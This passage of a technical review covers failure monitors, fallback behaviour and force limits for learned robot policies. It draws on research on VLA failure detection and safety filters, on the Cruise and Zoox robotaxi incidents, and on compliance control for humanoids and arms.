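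The monitor adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so a single odd image rarely triggers it. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, calibrating it on 50 successful runs in simulation and ten on the real robots. They compared two ways of combining the signals and three ways of setting the thresholds. They measured detection time as a fraction of the longest permitted run.

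| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected (%) | Successful runs with an alarm (%) | Detection time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Conformal, varies over the run | 72 | 16 | 47 |
| Both signals are high | Conformal, constant | 59 | 13 | 45 |
| Both signals are high | Separate quantile for each step | 92 | 35 | 30 |
| Either signal is high | Conformal, varies over the run | 98 | 82 | 8 |
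| Either signal is high | Conformal, constant | 93 | 57 | 20 |
| Either signal is high | Separate quantile for each step | 100 | 95 | 2 |

The third row gives Römer and colleagues' headline result, an average accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. With these settings, the monitor raises false alarms in about a third of successful runs, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover this type of threshold. They also chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on the same five tasks, so the monitor might do somewhat worse on a new task.

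The best row depends on the robot. If a failure could endanger people, Römer and colleagues suggest raising the alarm when either signal triggers. For a robot that folds towels, stopping in more than half of the successful runs would probably be unacceptable.

### Classifiers trained on successes and failures

If engineers can collect failed runs, they can train a classifier to recognise failure instead of relying on novelty. Gu and colleagues found that when a VLA was failing, its internal features tended to move into the same region whatever the task. Their detector, SAFE, is a small network that turns the features at each step into a number between 0 and 1. One version adds up these numbers during the run to produce a failure score. Training raises the score for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. Engineers only need to label each run as a success or failure, not mark when it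 went wrong.

Across four combinations of VLA and simulated task set, this version averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.78 on tasks absent from its training, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. It adds less than a millisecond per step. Gu and colleagues also tested it on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, three of them held out of training, and it did better than the methods they compared it with.

A running total could simply reflect how long a run lasts, since failed runs usually last longer. Römer and colleagues concluded that this is the main reason totals over the whole run recognise failures. Zhu and colleagues retrained SAFE on their own data and compared runs after exactly 60 actions, before any had finished. SAFE still reached a ROC-AUC of 0.81, which suggests that it does more than measure time.

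At the same point, VLA-Scope reached 0.85. Its second stage uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of failure from the predicted kind of change, 14 measures of the robot's movements so far and a compressed average of the VLA's internal features. Zhu and colleagues trained it on nine tasks at a time and tested it on the tenth.

The score predicts failure more accurately as the run goes on. ROC-AUC was 0.69 after ten actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60, which is three seconds at LIBERO's usual rate of 20 actions a second. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the score at the 60th action identified 70.7% of the runs that would fail and wrongly flagged 12.5% of those that would succeed. But a robot that stopped the first time the score passed 50% would, by the 60th action, have stopped in 83.5% of the failing runs and wrongly stopped in 50.7% of the successful ones.

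### When the calibration runs are no longer comparable

Conformal calibration assumes that new runs are interchangeable with the recorded ones. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee is weakest in changed conditions, where engineers most want a monitor.

FIPER's results are consistent with this. Römer and colleagues tested settings that should have kept the false alarm rate between 1% and 10%, but the average rates with the two conformal thresholds were 16% and 13%. One possible cause is that some of the successful test runs took place in altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Another is that the team trained the novelty networks on the same runs they used for calibration. Those runs would then look more familiar than new ones, making the threshold too low.

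In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make calibration more representative. They ran the policy again with distracting objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions, and used the new runs to train and calibrate a SAFE detector. They then tested the detector under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different starting poses on a real arm.

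F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. The reported values are averages over nine settings of α from 0.1 to 0.9.

| F1 | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real π0 | Real π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The varied runs helped in all four cases. But for π0 on the real arm, both detectors scored below a rule that predicts failure every time. The comparison is a little unfair because F1 doesn't count successful runs that a detector correctly leaves alone. Since the policy failed in about 58% of these runs, a constant alarm scores well despite being useless. Still, a detector with an F1 of 0.41 makes almost three errors, either false alarms or missed failures, for each failure it detects.

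Rajaprakash and colleagues also report gains in ROC-AUC, but they calculate it from the alarms at the nine settings of α. In their table, the rule that always predicts failure scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5. Their values therefore can't be compared with those of Gu and colleagues.

For calibration, the real π0 detector had only 14 successful runs from ordinary conditions and nine from varied ones, so a lack of data may explain some of its weakness. A more fundamental limitation is that the method prepares a detector only for changes that engineers anticipated. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee under other changes.

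A detector can also score highly at telling failure from success and still raise many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) placed a black rectangle over part of the camera image in five simulated tasks, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear classifier on the activity of one inner layer to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, but tested it on the last 15. Within failed runs, it ranked those 15 steps above earlier ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.97. When they shifted the image sideways instead, without retraining, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.69.

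With an alarm threshold in place, the same classifier produced an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on unaltered images. Much of this is due to the threshold, which was set at the 95th percentile of the scores of individual steps. By construction, 5% of ordinary steps score above it, which is an average of 15 steps in a 300-step run. Conformal calibration avoids this problem by setting the threshold from the highest score in each run. Some of the warnings may also have been correct, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs on unaltered images.

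The 0.97 figure is probably too favourable, since Mahato and Ren trained and tested the classifier on runs with the same tasks and starting positions. It is also hard to explain why OpenVLA had no failures in 100 runs with altered colours when it failed so often on unaltered images from the same starting positions. The study is better evidence that a monitor can rank well and still raise frequent alarms than that it can predict failure in new runs.

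### Testing performance instead of inputs

Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2022), in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, detect unfamiliar conditions from how well the robot performs rather than from how unusual its inputs look. They train a policy using PAC-Bayes, a method from statistical learning theory that also gives a lower bound on the policy's average performance. The bound holds with high probability in environments drawn from the training distribution. If the robot performs worse than the bound in new environments, by more than chance would explain, they conclude that those environments come from a different distribution.

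As a simplified example, suppose that the bound limits failures to 10% of runs, and that the robot fails in six of its first 20 runs in a new warehouse. If the true failure rate were still 10%, the chance of six or more failures would be about 1%, so this result is good evidence of a harmful shift, whatever the warehouse looks like. If the walls are a new colour but the robot fails in only one of 20 runs, the test raises no alarm. Farid and colleagues count this insensitivity to irrelevant changes as an advantage of the test over the methods they compared it with.

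Their test bounds both false alarms and missed shifts, whereas conformal calibration on successful runs bounds only false alarms. However, it needs the results of completed runs, so a company could use it to decide to withdraw its robots from the warehouse after six failures, but not to stop the arm during the first one. It therefore complements a monitor that works within a run.

### How far the robot moves before the alarm

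A correct alarm prevents harm only if it comes early enough. If a monitor checks the robot every 0.5 seconds and raises the alarm after three suspicious results in a row, the alarm comes 1 to 1.5 seconds after the trouble starts, depending on how soon the next check falls. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 50 to 75 cm in that time, and 75 cm is roughly the full reach of many robot arms.

In general, a monitor that needs m suspicious results at intervals of Δt, and takes a time c to compute each one, lets a robot with speed v travel up to

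d = v · (mΔt + c)

before the alarm, plus its braking distance. At 0.1 m/s, the same hand would travel 15 cm. With a single check every 20 milliseconds, it would travel 1 cm at the original speed, but the monitor would lose the protection that repeated checks give against false alarms. If each check had a 5% chance of a false result and the checks were independent, three in a row would all be false only about once in 8,000 times. Successive camera images are so similar that the real benefit is much smaller.

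A walking robot may fall in 1.5 seconds, as it did in some of the simulated attacks by Shi and colleagues. A blow from a robot arm is over much sooner, so a monitor has to raise the alarm before contact. A later alarm can only shorten the time the arm keeps pressing on what it hit.

Published detection times are usually measured from the start of the run, not from the moment something goes wrong, so they don't show whether these monitors are fast enough. Gu and colleagues came closest to the right measure by having people mark the point of failure in each failed run. SAFE could raise an alarm early in a run, potentially before that point. But the marked failures included missed grasps and dropped objects, so the comparison doesn't give the time between an alarm and a dangerous contact.

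Agia argues that the two parts of the combined monitor can work at different speeds. Erratic movement needs a fast check because it may cause a collision, while a robot that is merely making no progress can wait for the video model. That model, GPT-4o from 2024, took 14 seconds on average to answer. The delay is reasonable if the robot has stalled in free space, but not if it is pressing someone's hand against a table. In the second case, the arm hardly moves and its successive plans may agree perfectly, so STAC, the fast check, could miss the problem.

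## What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot then does something safer than carrying on. The behaviour it switches to is its fallback, and the most common fallback is to stop. Stopping suits an arm in free space or a car on an empty road, but in other situations it can injure somebody or make an existing injury worse.

### When stopping does harm

Engineers can stop a machine by cutting the power at once, by bringing it to a controlled halt and then cutting the power, or by halting it and leaving the power on.

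Stopping the robot doesn't free a hand that its arm has pinned against a table, because the motors keep pressing if the power stays on and the brakes usually lock the joints if it goes off. The arm has to back away, but that can also hurt the person if the gripper has closed on a finger.

A standing humanoid falls if it loses power. If the 47 kg, 1.8-metre H1 toppled like a rigid rod, it would release about 415 joules and its head would hit the floor at 7.3 m/s. A real robot's joints would fold, changing the fall, but it could still hurt a person beside it. A drone whose propellers stop at 20 metres hits the ground at about 20 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Two Amazon drones crashed in Oregon because their software cut the power in flight.

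When a car brakes suddenly, the driver behind must react in time to avoid hitting it. Suppose two vehicles travel at 11 m/s (about 25 mph), and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the car in front also brakes at 8 m/s², the second driver needs a gap of 16.5 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 3 m/s², 5.4 metres is enough.

### Zoox's recall for hard braking

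Two crashes in April 2024 show this problem in real cars. Both involved Toyota Highlanders fitted with the driving system of Zoox, a driverless taxi company, and both left a motorcyclist with minor injuries, according to NHTSA. Each car had a safety driver on board.

The chronology Zoox attached to its recall filing describes two motorcycle crashes. In Las Vegas, a Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the car. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the braking helped cause the crash.

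According to Claims Journal (2025), the problem with cyclists could occur when the car's traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) counts four collisions that the system's hard braking contributed to, three of them with injuries. Zoox filed the recall in March 2025, four months after it had finished updating its fleet. It had told the regulator that, in its preliminary view, neither issue was a defect because the situations were unlikely and the harm was slight. It also reported that neither issue had recurred after 28 April 2024.

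The evidence for distribution shift is weak. The chronology doesn't record whether a learned model made the wrong prediction or what its training data contained. Motorcyclists may legally ride between lanes in California, so a car tested there should be able to handle it. The crashes are better evidence that a cautious response can be dangerous when the software gives too little weight to the traffic behind the car.

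### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on with her underneath. The most detailed account is a technical report by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the report's scattered timelines and criticised the car's design.

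The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way and a human-driven Nissan was approaching.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane. |
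| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. The car is 6.55 metres from the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.25 | The car begins to command braking and steering, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over. |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion. |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels' rotations and begins to stop the car. |
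| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on. |

Cruise had designed the pull-over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Koopman points out that the term doesn't promise the lowest possible risk. In this case the manoeuvre went wrong in four steps:

1. The collision software had to decide what the car had hit. It treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person, so it made no difference that the car had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian.
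2. The software also had to decide where the impact had occurred, and for this it used the latest tracked positions of nearby objects. The lidars that supplied them could hardly see the woman just before impact. Only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view, and the software placed her at the side of the car.
3. For a side impact, the software chose a milder response. The car was to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.
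4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled. The software therefore concluded that it still had to move.

A wide-angle camera on the left of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. A check meant to catch mechanical trouble reacted to the wheel slip and ended the dragging. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

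### What the unusual event explains

Cars very rarely throw a person in front of another car. Cruise described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Cruise's car had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute, and its classification of her became intermittent within a second of the Nissan's impact. This is consistent with distribution shift, since a person tumbling over a car looks very different from one walking. But Cruise blacked out much of the section on perception before releasing the report, and there is no public account of the training data.

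The unusual event doesn't fully explain even the first impact. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the woman landed, would have avoided contact. The car sent its command about half a second after that. A human driver would probably have done no better, because people typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

About five seconds before it hit the woman, the car had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its planner considered only conflicts with the car's own path. Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That seems to conflict with Exponent's own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment at which braking would have prevented the second impact.

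Koopman adds that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. A learned model had predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

The car dragged the woman mainly because of how its fallback was designed. The software misjudged the side of the impact because of the strange posture of her body, but the design let that one estimate, made when the sensors had their worst view of her, set the car moving a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. The car had just hit something that it treated as a person, and its rules did not require it to find out where that person was. Exponent itself says that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

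A simple comparison shows how certain the software should have been. Let p be the probability that somebody is under the car and D the harm from dragging them. Let q be the probability that another vehicle hits the car if it waits, and R the harm from that. Moving is the better choice only if

p · D < q · R

Suppose, for illustration, that D is ten times R and q is 1%. Then p must be below 0.1%. After a collision with a person who has disappeared from view, p is surely far higher.

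Waiting would also have given remote staff a chance to intervene. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision, and suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking traffic may have discouraged designers from making cars wait.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers 950 driving systems, supports this division of causes. According to the report, the car would have remained stationary with an updated collision detection subsystem. New software would therefore have been enough to prevent the dragging, even with the same sensors and the same unusual event. The dragging is best classed as a design-condition failure, though distribution shift may have caused the false estimate that triggered it.

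### A fallen scooter rider and a street full of smoke

Nineteen months later, a Zoox robotaxi nearly repeated the mistake. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes an electric scooter rider who ran into a stopped, unoccupied car in San Francisco and fell right beside it. The car then started to move but didn't touch the rider. At speeds below 0.5 m/s, the software could lose track of a person lying in certain places next to the car. Zoox paused its driverless service and updated the 270 affected systems within two weeks.

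Cars from two companies set off with an undetected person lying underneath or alongside. Designers can't treat this as a rare exception when they write the rules for moving off, because a fallen person is to be expected after a collision.

Unfamiliar conditions can also make a car stop in a bad place. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a car that entered heavy smoke hiding an active fire scene in June 2026. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. There were no cones to warn the car, and the filing says that the software might not detect heavy smoke. Distribution shift is therefore a plausible cause, although the filing leaves the field for the cause blank. Stopping was only a temporary solution because a car parked in a fire scene can get in the way of firefighters, and a person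 had to choose the next move. Waymo's car at the flooded road, by contrast, slowed down when it should have stopped.

### Keeping a safe state within reach

A fallback works only if the robot can still carry it out when the alarm comes. Planners can ensure this by accepting only plans that end in a safe state. For a car in fog that can see a distance d ahead, the condition is

v · t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

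where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car that can see 30 metres may travel at 12 m/s. If the fog thickens and it can see only 10 metres, the limit is 6.4 m/s.

The planner repeats the search at every step. When it finds a new plan that ends safely, the robot takes the first action of that plan. When it finds none, the robot follows the rest of the previous safe plan. The robot can therefore always reach a safe state, provided that the planner's model of the world is right and that the state it classifies as safe really is safe. Both assumptions failed in the Cruise car, which had no record of the woman underneath it and treated the kerb as a safe destination.

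Sinha and colleagues argued in 2022 that engineers cannot identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components, so safety guarantees always rest on assumptions. A planner with such a guarantee protects only against the hazards in its model.

### Fallback goals from language and vision models

Choosing the right fallback can require general knowledge. A drone with a failing battery might land on a flat roof, but not if the roof is on fire. Large language models can supply much of this knowledge but may take seconds to respond, while the drone keeps moving.

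Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, divided the work between a fast check and a slow one. The fast check converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with those from normal operation. If the scene looks unusual, a larger language model decides whether it matters and which of several prepared fallbacks to use. Until the answer arrives, the planner keeps all of them possible. If the model needs at most K steps to answer, the planner requires

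x(K) ∈ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

where x(K) is the robot's state after K steps and Rᵢ is the set of states from which it can still carry out fallback i. A drone that flies at 5 m/s and waits two seconds for an answer covers 10 metres, and every landing site on its list must still be reachable from there. A longer list gives the language model more choice but restricts the drone's route more.

In the paper's experiments, the fast check detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned step by step, even when it used a fairly small language model. This supports using a separate fast check for detection. It is weaker evidence about whether the slow model chooses well among the fallbacks, which engineers still have to prepare by hand.

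FORTRESS, which Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, does not use a fixed list of fallbacks. The slow reasoning happens during normal operation, when a vision-language model periodically identifies places where the robot could go in an emergency and predicts what might go wrong. After an alarm, a fast planner computes a route to one of these places that avoids areas resembling the predicted dangers.

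FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than slow models queried only when trouble arose, both on synthetic tests and on data from an ANYmal robot. It also improved safety and the planner's success rate in simulation and on a real drone. Still, the preparation can be out of date or incomplete. A roof that was empty at the model's last check may now have people on it, and the planner is not set up to avoid dangers that the model failed to predict.

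### Safety filters that use a learned model

Some filters check every proposed action, even when there has been no alarm about the policy, and replace any that would lead to a forbidden state. Engineers can define the forbidden states for a collision as distances, but a spill is much harder to define this way.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore used a world model, a network that learns to predict what will follow from an action. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, called a latent state, and makes its predictions in that form. A classifier gives each state a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. The filter then needs the value

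V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

where f(z, a) is the state that the model predicts after action a. V is the worst margin that the robot will meet from now on if it always takes the best available action. The filter's rule is:

- If V(f(z, a)) is above a small threshold for the policy's action a, carry out a.
- Otherwise, carry out the action with the highest value.

Suppose an arm is lifting an open bag of sweets. The policy's next action leads to a state with a margin of 3, so a check of that state alone would allow the action. But the bag would then be swinging so fast that even with the best recovery, the margin would fall to −1 and the sweets would spill. The value is therefore −1, and the filter rejects the action. It carries out a slower lift instead, which has a worst future margin of 2.

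Nakamura and colleagues tested such filters in simulation and on a Franka arm. The filters kept the arm from spilling a bag's contents and from toppling objects in a cluttered scene, whether a person or a learned policy was in control. The world model had learned from recordings that included failures and random movements, and nobody had to demonstrate recoveries.

The filter relies on its model's predictions, so distribution shift can cause the policy and the filter to fail at the same time. If the training bags were all light, the model may predict a worst margin of 2 for a heavy bag that will spill, and the filter then allows the action.

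Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) address this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their filter also estimates how uncertain the world model is about its own prediction and treats high uncertainty as a failure. In simplified form, the margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), τ − u }

where u is the uncertainty and τ is a threshold that the team set by conformal calibration. If τ is 0.5 and u is 0.8 for the heavy bag, the margin is −0.3 and the filter looks for a more familiar action. In simulation and on a Franka arm, this version detected potentially unsafe situations in advance and proposed safe actions that stayed within the model's experience.

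The filter still depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and the calibration assumes conditions like those in which the team set the threshold. If the robot is already in an unfamiliar state, every action may fall below the threshold, and the filter then picks the action with the highest of several unreliable values. The experiments also used objects on a table and did not measure how well such a filter would protect a person.

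### Robots that kneel or sit

A humanoid can stop without collapsing by lowering itself toward the ground. Halving the height of its centre of mass halves the energy a fall can release, and a stable seated robot doesn't need to balance.

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics announced a humanoid that does this. The robot, Digit 5, can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (23 kg). It uses cameras and other vision-based sensors to look for people, and it moves out of the way, stands still or sits down depending on the kind of human presence it detects. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as somebody comes round a corner. The video shows that the manoeuvre is possible, but Tangermann gives no figures for how often the robot detects people in time.

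Sitting down takes time. If it took two seconds, the robot would have to start when a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s was still 2.8 metres away, or when a child running at 3 m/s was 6 metres away. Near a blind corner, it may not be able to see that far. Sitting down also requires suitable ground. A robot can't sit down on a narrow stair, and if soft ground has already disrupted its walking policy, the policy that lowers it may do no better.

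In 2025, ISO was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Because its scope is industrial, even the finished version would not be written for a humanoid in a home or at a public show like the one in Xinjiang.

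## Limiting force whatever the policy commands

To kneel or brake in time, a robot must first detect the danger. Engineers can also accept that some commands will be wrong, and design the robot to limit its force so that those commands do less damage. This approach needs no test for unfamiliar conditions because the limit applies to every command, but it therefore restricts correct commands too.

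### Caps on torque, speed and distance to the target

A cap on motor torque limits how hard a blocked arm can press, but also how much it can lift. Suppose an arm turns around one joint, with the robot's hand 50 cm from the axis, and that holding the arm level takes 10 newton-metres and holding a 5 kg load in the hand takes another 25. The cap then has to be at least 35 newton-metres. When the loaded arm presses downwards, gravity adds 35 newton-metres to the motor's 35, and the robot's hand can press with 140 N. This is the clamping limit for a person's hand, so an arm that had to lift more would exceed it.

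A speed cap reduces the force of an impact but slows the robot. The arm in the earlier impact calculation, with an effective mass of 7 kg, would hit a face with the 65 N limit force at 0.14 m/s. At that speed, a 50 cm reach takes 3.6 seconds. A tight speed cap is also a poor choice for legs, because a robot that trips has to move a foot quickly to catch itself.

The third option is to cap the distance between the target and the hand's actual position. A blocked arm presses with a force F = K · d, where K is the stiffness and d is this distance, so the cap limits the force. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) used such a cap on a Franka arm that assembled small parts. During training, they varied the stiffness and the cap so that the largest force the policy could command ranged from 6.4 to 20 N.

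For example, a stiffness of 600 N/m and a cap of 2 cm limit the force to 12 N. The cap also limits the arm's speed, because in free space the hand stops accelerating when the braking term, D · v, equals the spring term, K · d. FORGE sets D to 2√K, which gives a top speed of about 0.24 m/s. A 7 kg arm at that speed would still hit a face with about 110 N, because the 12 N limit doesn't cover the force from the arm's momentum.

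### Impedance control

Impedance control makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

F = K(x* − x) − D · v

Here x* is the target position of the hand, x its actual position and v its velocity. Software converts F into a torque for each joint. This is the PD law applied to the hand instead of to individual joints, so engineers can choose how softly the hand yields in each direction.

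*A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) tested a controller of this type with an image-based policy that had learned to wipe a whiteboard. In one test, an unfamiliar object on the board made the policy wrongly send the arm to the right, where it hit a plastic bottle that somebody was holding. The controller detected the contact from joint measurements and stopped the arm's posture control from pushing towards the bottle, while the hand continued to follow the policy's wrong command. A comparison controller pressed with nearly three times the force and crushed the bottle.

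Low gains alone don't make a learned policy gentle, because the policy can move its target against a push. Suppose that it moves the target by s centimetres for every centimetre the hand gives way. A person pushing the hand then feels a stiffness of

K_eq = K(1 + s)

In the earlier example of a 30 N push, s was 4, which made the hand five times as stiff. A negative s makes the hand less stiff. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes both cases. A policy with low gains held its pose stiffly after training with random pushes and a strict position reward. Another policy yielded smoothly despite high gains, because its reward tolerated position errors and penalised abrupt corrections.

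One remedy is to limit, during training, how sharply the policy's output can change with its input. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) does this to keep the combined stiffness below a chosen bound.

Without such a bound, the stiffness of a learned controller can be hard to predict. *CEER2* (2026) measured a median of about 600 N/m for a humanoid's movement policy, but the value varied widely without any command to change it. Adding a second policy that adjusts the first one's targets gave better control. When the commanded stiffness was 200 N/m, the pair averaged 242 N/m, with a standard deviation of 56 N/m. A single policy trained to do both jobs averaged 317 N/m, with a standard deviation of 512 N/m.

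### How SoftMimic learns to yield

Margolis and colleagues taught a humanoid to yield by example. Before training, a computer generates the examples from a recorded human motion:

1. It chooses a moment in the recording, one of the robot's hands and a stiffness K between 40 and 1,000 N/m.
2. It chooses how far the hand should give way, d, and calculates the force that would cause this, K · d, which may not exceed 140 N.
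3. An inverse kinematics solver, a program that finds joint angles to put body parts in given places, computes a posture for the whole body. Moving the hand by the right amount has the highest priority, followed by keeping the feet in place, staying balanced and resembling the original motion.
4. If the result is physically impossible, the computer reduces the force by a fifth and tries again. It discards the example if the force becomes negligible.

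One minute of recorded motion produces 40 minutes of examples. The policy trains by reinforcement learning while simulated forces pull on the robot's hands. It receives the original motion and the desired stiffness, but is rewarded for matching a version of the motion that yields to the forces. At 100 N/m, a 30 N push should move the hand 30 cm, and at 1,000 N/m only 3 cm. The policy receives no force reading, so it has to infer the push from the robot's joints.

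The errors in that inference determine the range of stiffness. Margolis and colleagues wanted the hand to be accurate to 10 cm and the force to 10 N. Their force estimate was off by about 4 N, which displaces the hand by 10 cm at the lower limit of 40 N/m. Their position estimate was off by about 1 cm, which changes the force by 10 N at the upper limit of 1,000 N/m.

The researchers compared SoftMimic with the stiff, tracking-only policy described earlier. In simulation, the robot raised an arm beside a wall, clipped the corner of a table while walking, and bent down to a box that was not in the position the motion was designed for. SoftMimic hit the obstacles with roughly half the stiff policy's force. That reduction is useful but doesn't make every collision safe. If the stiff robot hit a face with 450 N, half that force would still be more than three times the limit.

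The stiff baseline's measured stiffness of 550 N/m probably understates the stiffness of its arms, because the robot tended to shuffle its feet when pushed and the measurement included this movement as yielding.

SoftMimic tracked motions less accurately than the baseline when nothing touched the robot. Its average joint error was 5.0 degrees in box picking, against 2.0 for the baseline, though the two were close in walking (6.4 and 6.1). A real G1 also yielded to pushes and lifted boxes of several widths, but the comparison of collision forces comes from simulation. Each policy learned only one motion, with forces applied only to the hands.

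### Force measurements on humanoids

*GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) added a force cap to the spring. Virtual springs pull the robot's shoulders, elbows and hands towards their targets, but the force of each spring stops growing at a chosen limit between 5 and 15 N. With a stiffness of 100 N/m and a limit of 10 N, the spring pulls the hand with 10 N whether the hand is 10 cm or 50 cm from its target. The cap is only part of the behaviour that the policy learns to copy, so nothing physically prevents a larger force. On the real robot, the force occasionally exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 N.

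The team tested this on a real G1 by pulling its wrist with a force gauge. With the limit at 10 N, the arm gave way at 5 to 15 N. A comparison policy trained without pushes needed a peak of 24.6 N, and one trained with pushes of up to 30 N needed 51.1 N. When the robot hugged a mannequin that stood out of position, pressure pads showed that GentleHumanoid's forces stayed bounded. The comparison policies pressed harder and less predictably, or failed to complete the hug. Under these policies, the robot also squeezed a balloon until it lost its balance and dropped the balloon.

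The wrist test fits the argument that training with pushes teaches a robot to resist them. But in the simulated version, the policy trained without pushes produced the higher force at the hand, more than 20 N compared with about 13 N for the policy trained with them.

In *CompliantBot*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in a more controlled way in simulation. They trained a G1 controller in three ways and pulled on various parts of its body with 5 or 10 N. The ordinary controller gave way by 10.0 cm. Adding pulls to its training without changing the reward reduced this distance to 6.8 cm. The full CompliantBot method increased it to 18.8 cm by rewarding low contact force and giving the original task less weight during a pull.

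Yielding further doesn't always reduce the force by much. When Li and colleagues attached a simulated spring of 50 N/m, CompliantBot lowered the average force only from 7.3 to 6.8 N. The force fell more, from 13.5 to 10.3 N, when a softer spring pulled on the wrist of a walking robot.

*CompliantWBC* (Do, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses a 70 kg robot, which weighs about twice as much as the G1. Training applies forces to the pelvis as well as the arms, so the robot learns to yield with its legs and trunk. The paper measures how far each pushed body part is from the position an ideal spring would allow. In simulation, the average distance was 2.6 cm for CompliantWBC, 3.9 cm for the paper's own version of GentleHumanoid and 6.8 cm for a stiff controller. A robot that is too soft also scores badly on this measure, which would not happen if the measure were simply how far the robot yields.

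| System | What the team measured in simulation | Tests on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SoftMimic | Peak collision force, stiffness | Demonstrations |
| GentleHumanoid | Force at the hand, elbow and shoulder | Force at the wrist, pressure in a hug, handling a balloon |
| CompliantWBC | Distance from the ideal position, joints near their torque limit, success | Demonstrations of five tasks |
| CompliantBot | Yielding distance, force of a spring, survival | Demonstrations of pulls on the wrist and torso |

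GentleHumanoid therefore has the best physical evidence of the four, although its tests involved a handheld gauge and a mannequin rather than accidental collisions with people.

### Force thresholds and force sensing on arms

FORGE combines its cap on the target distance with a softer limit that the policy learns. During training in simulation, the policy loses reward in proportion to how far the contact force exceeds a threshold:

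penalty = β · max(0, |F| − F_th)

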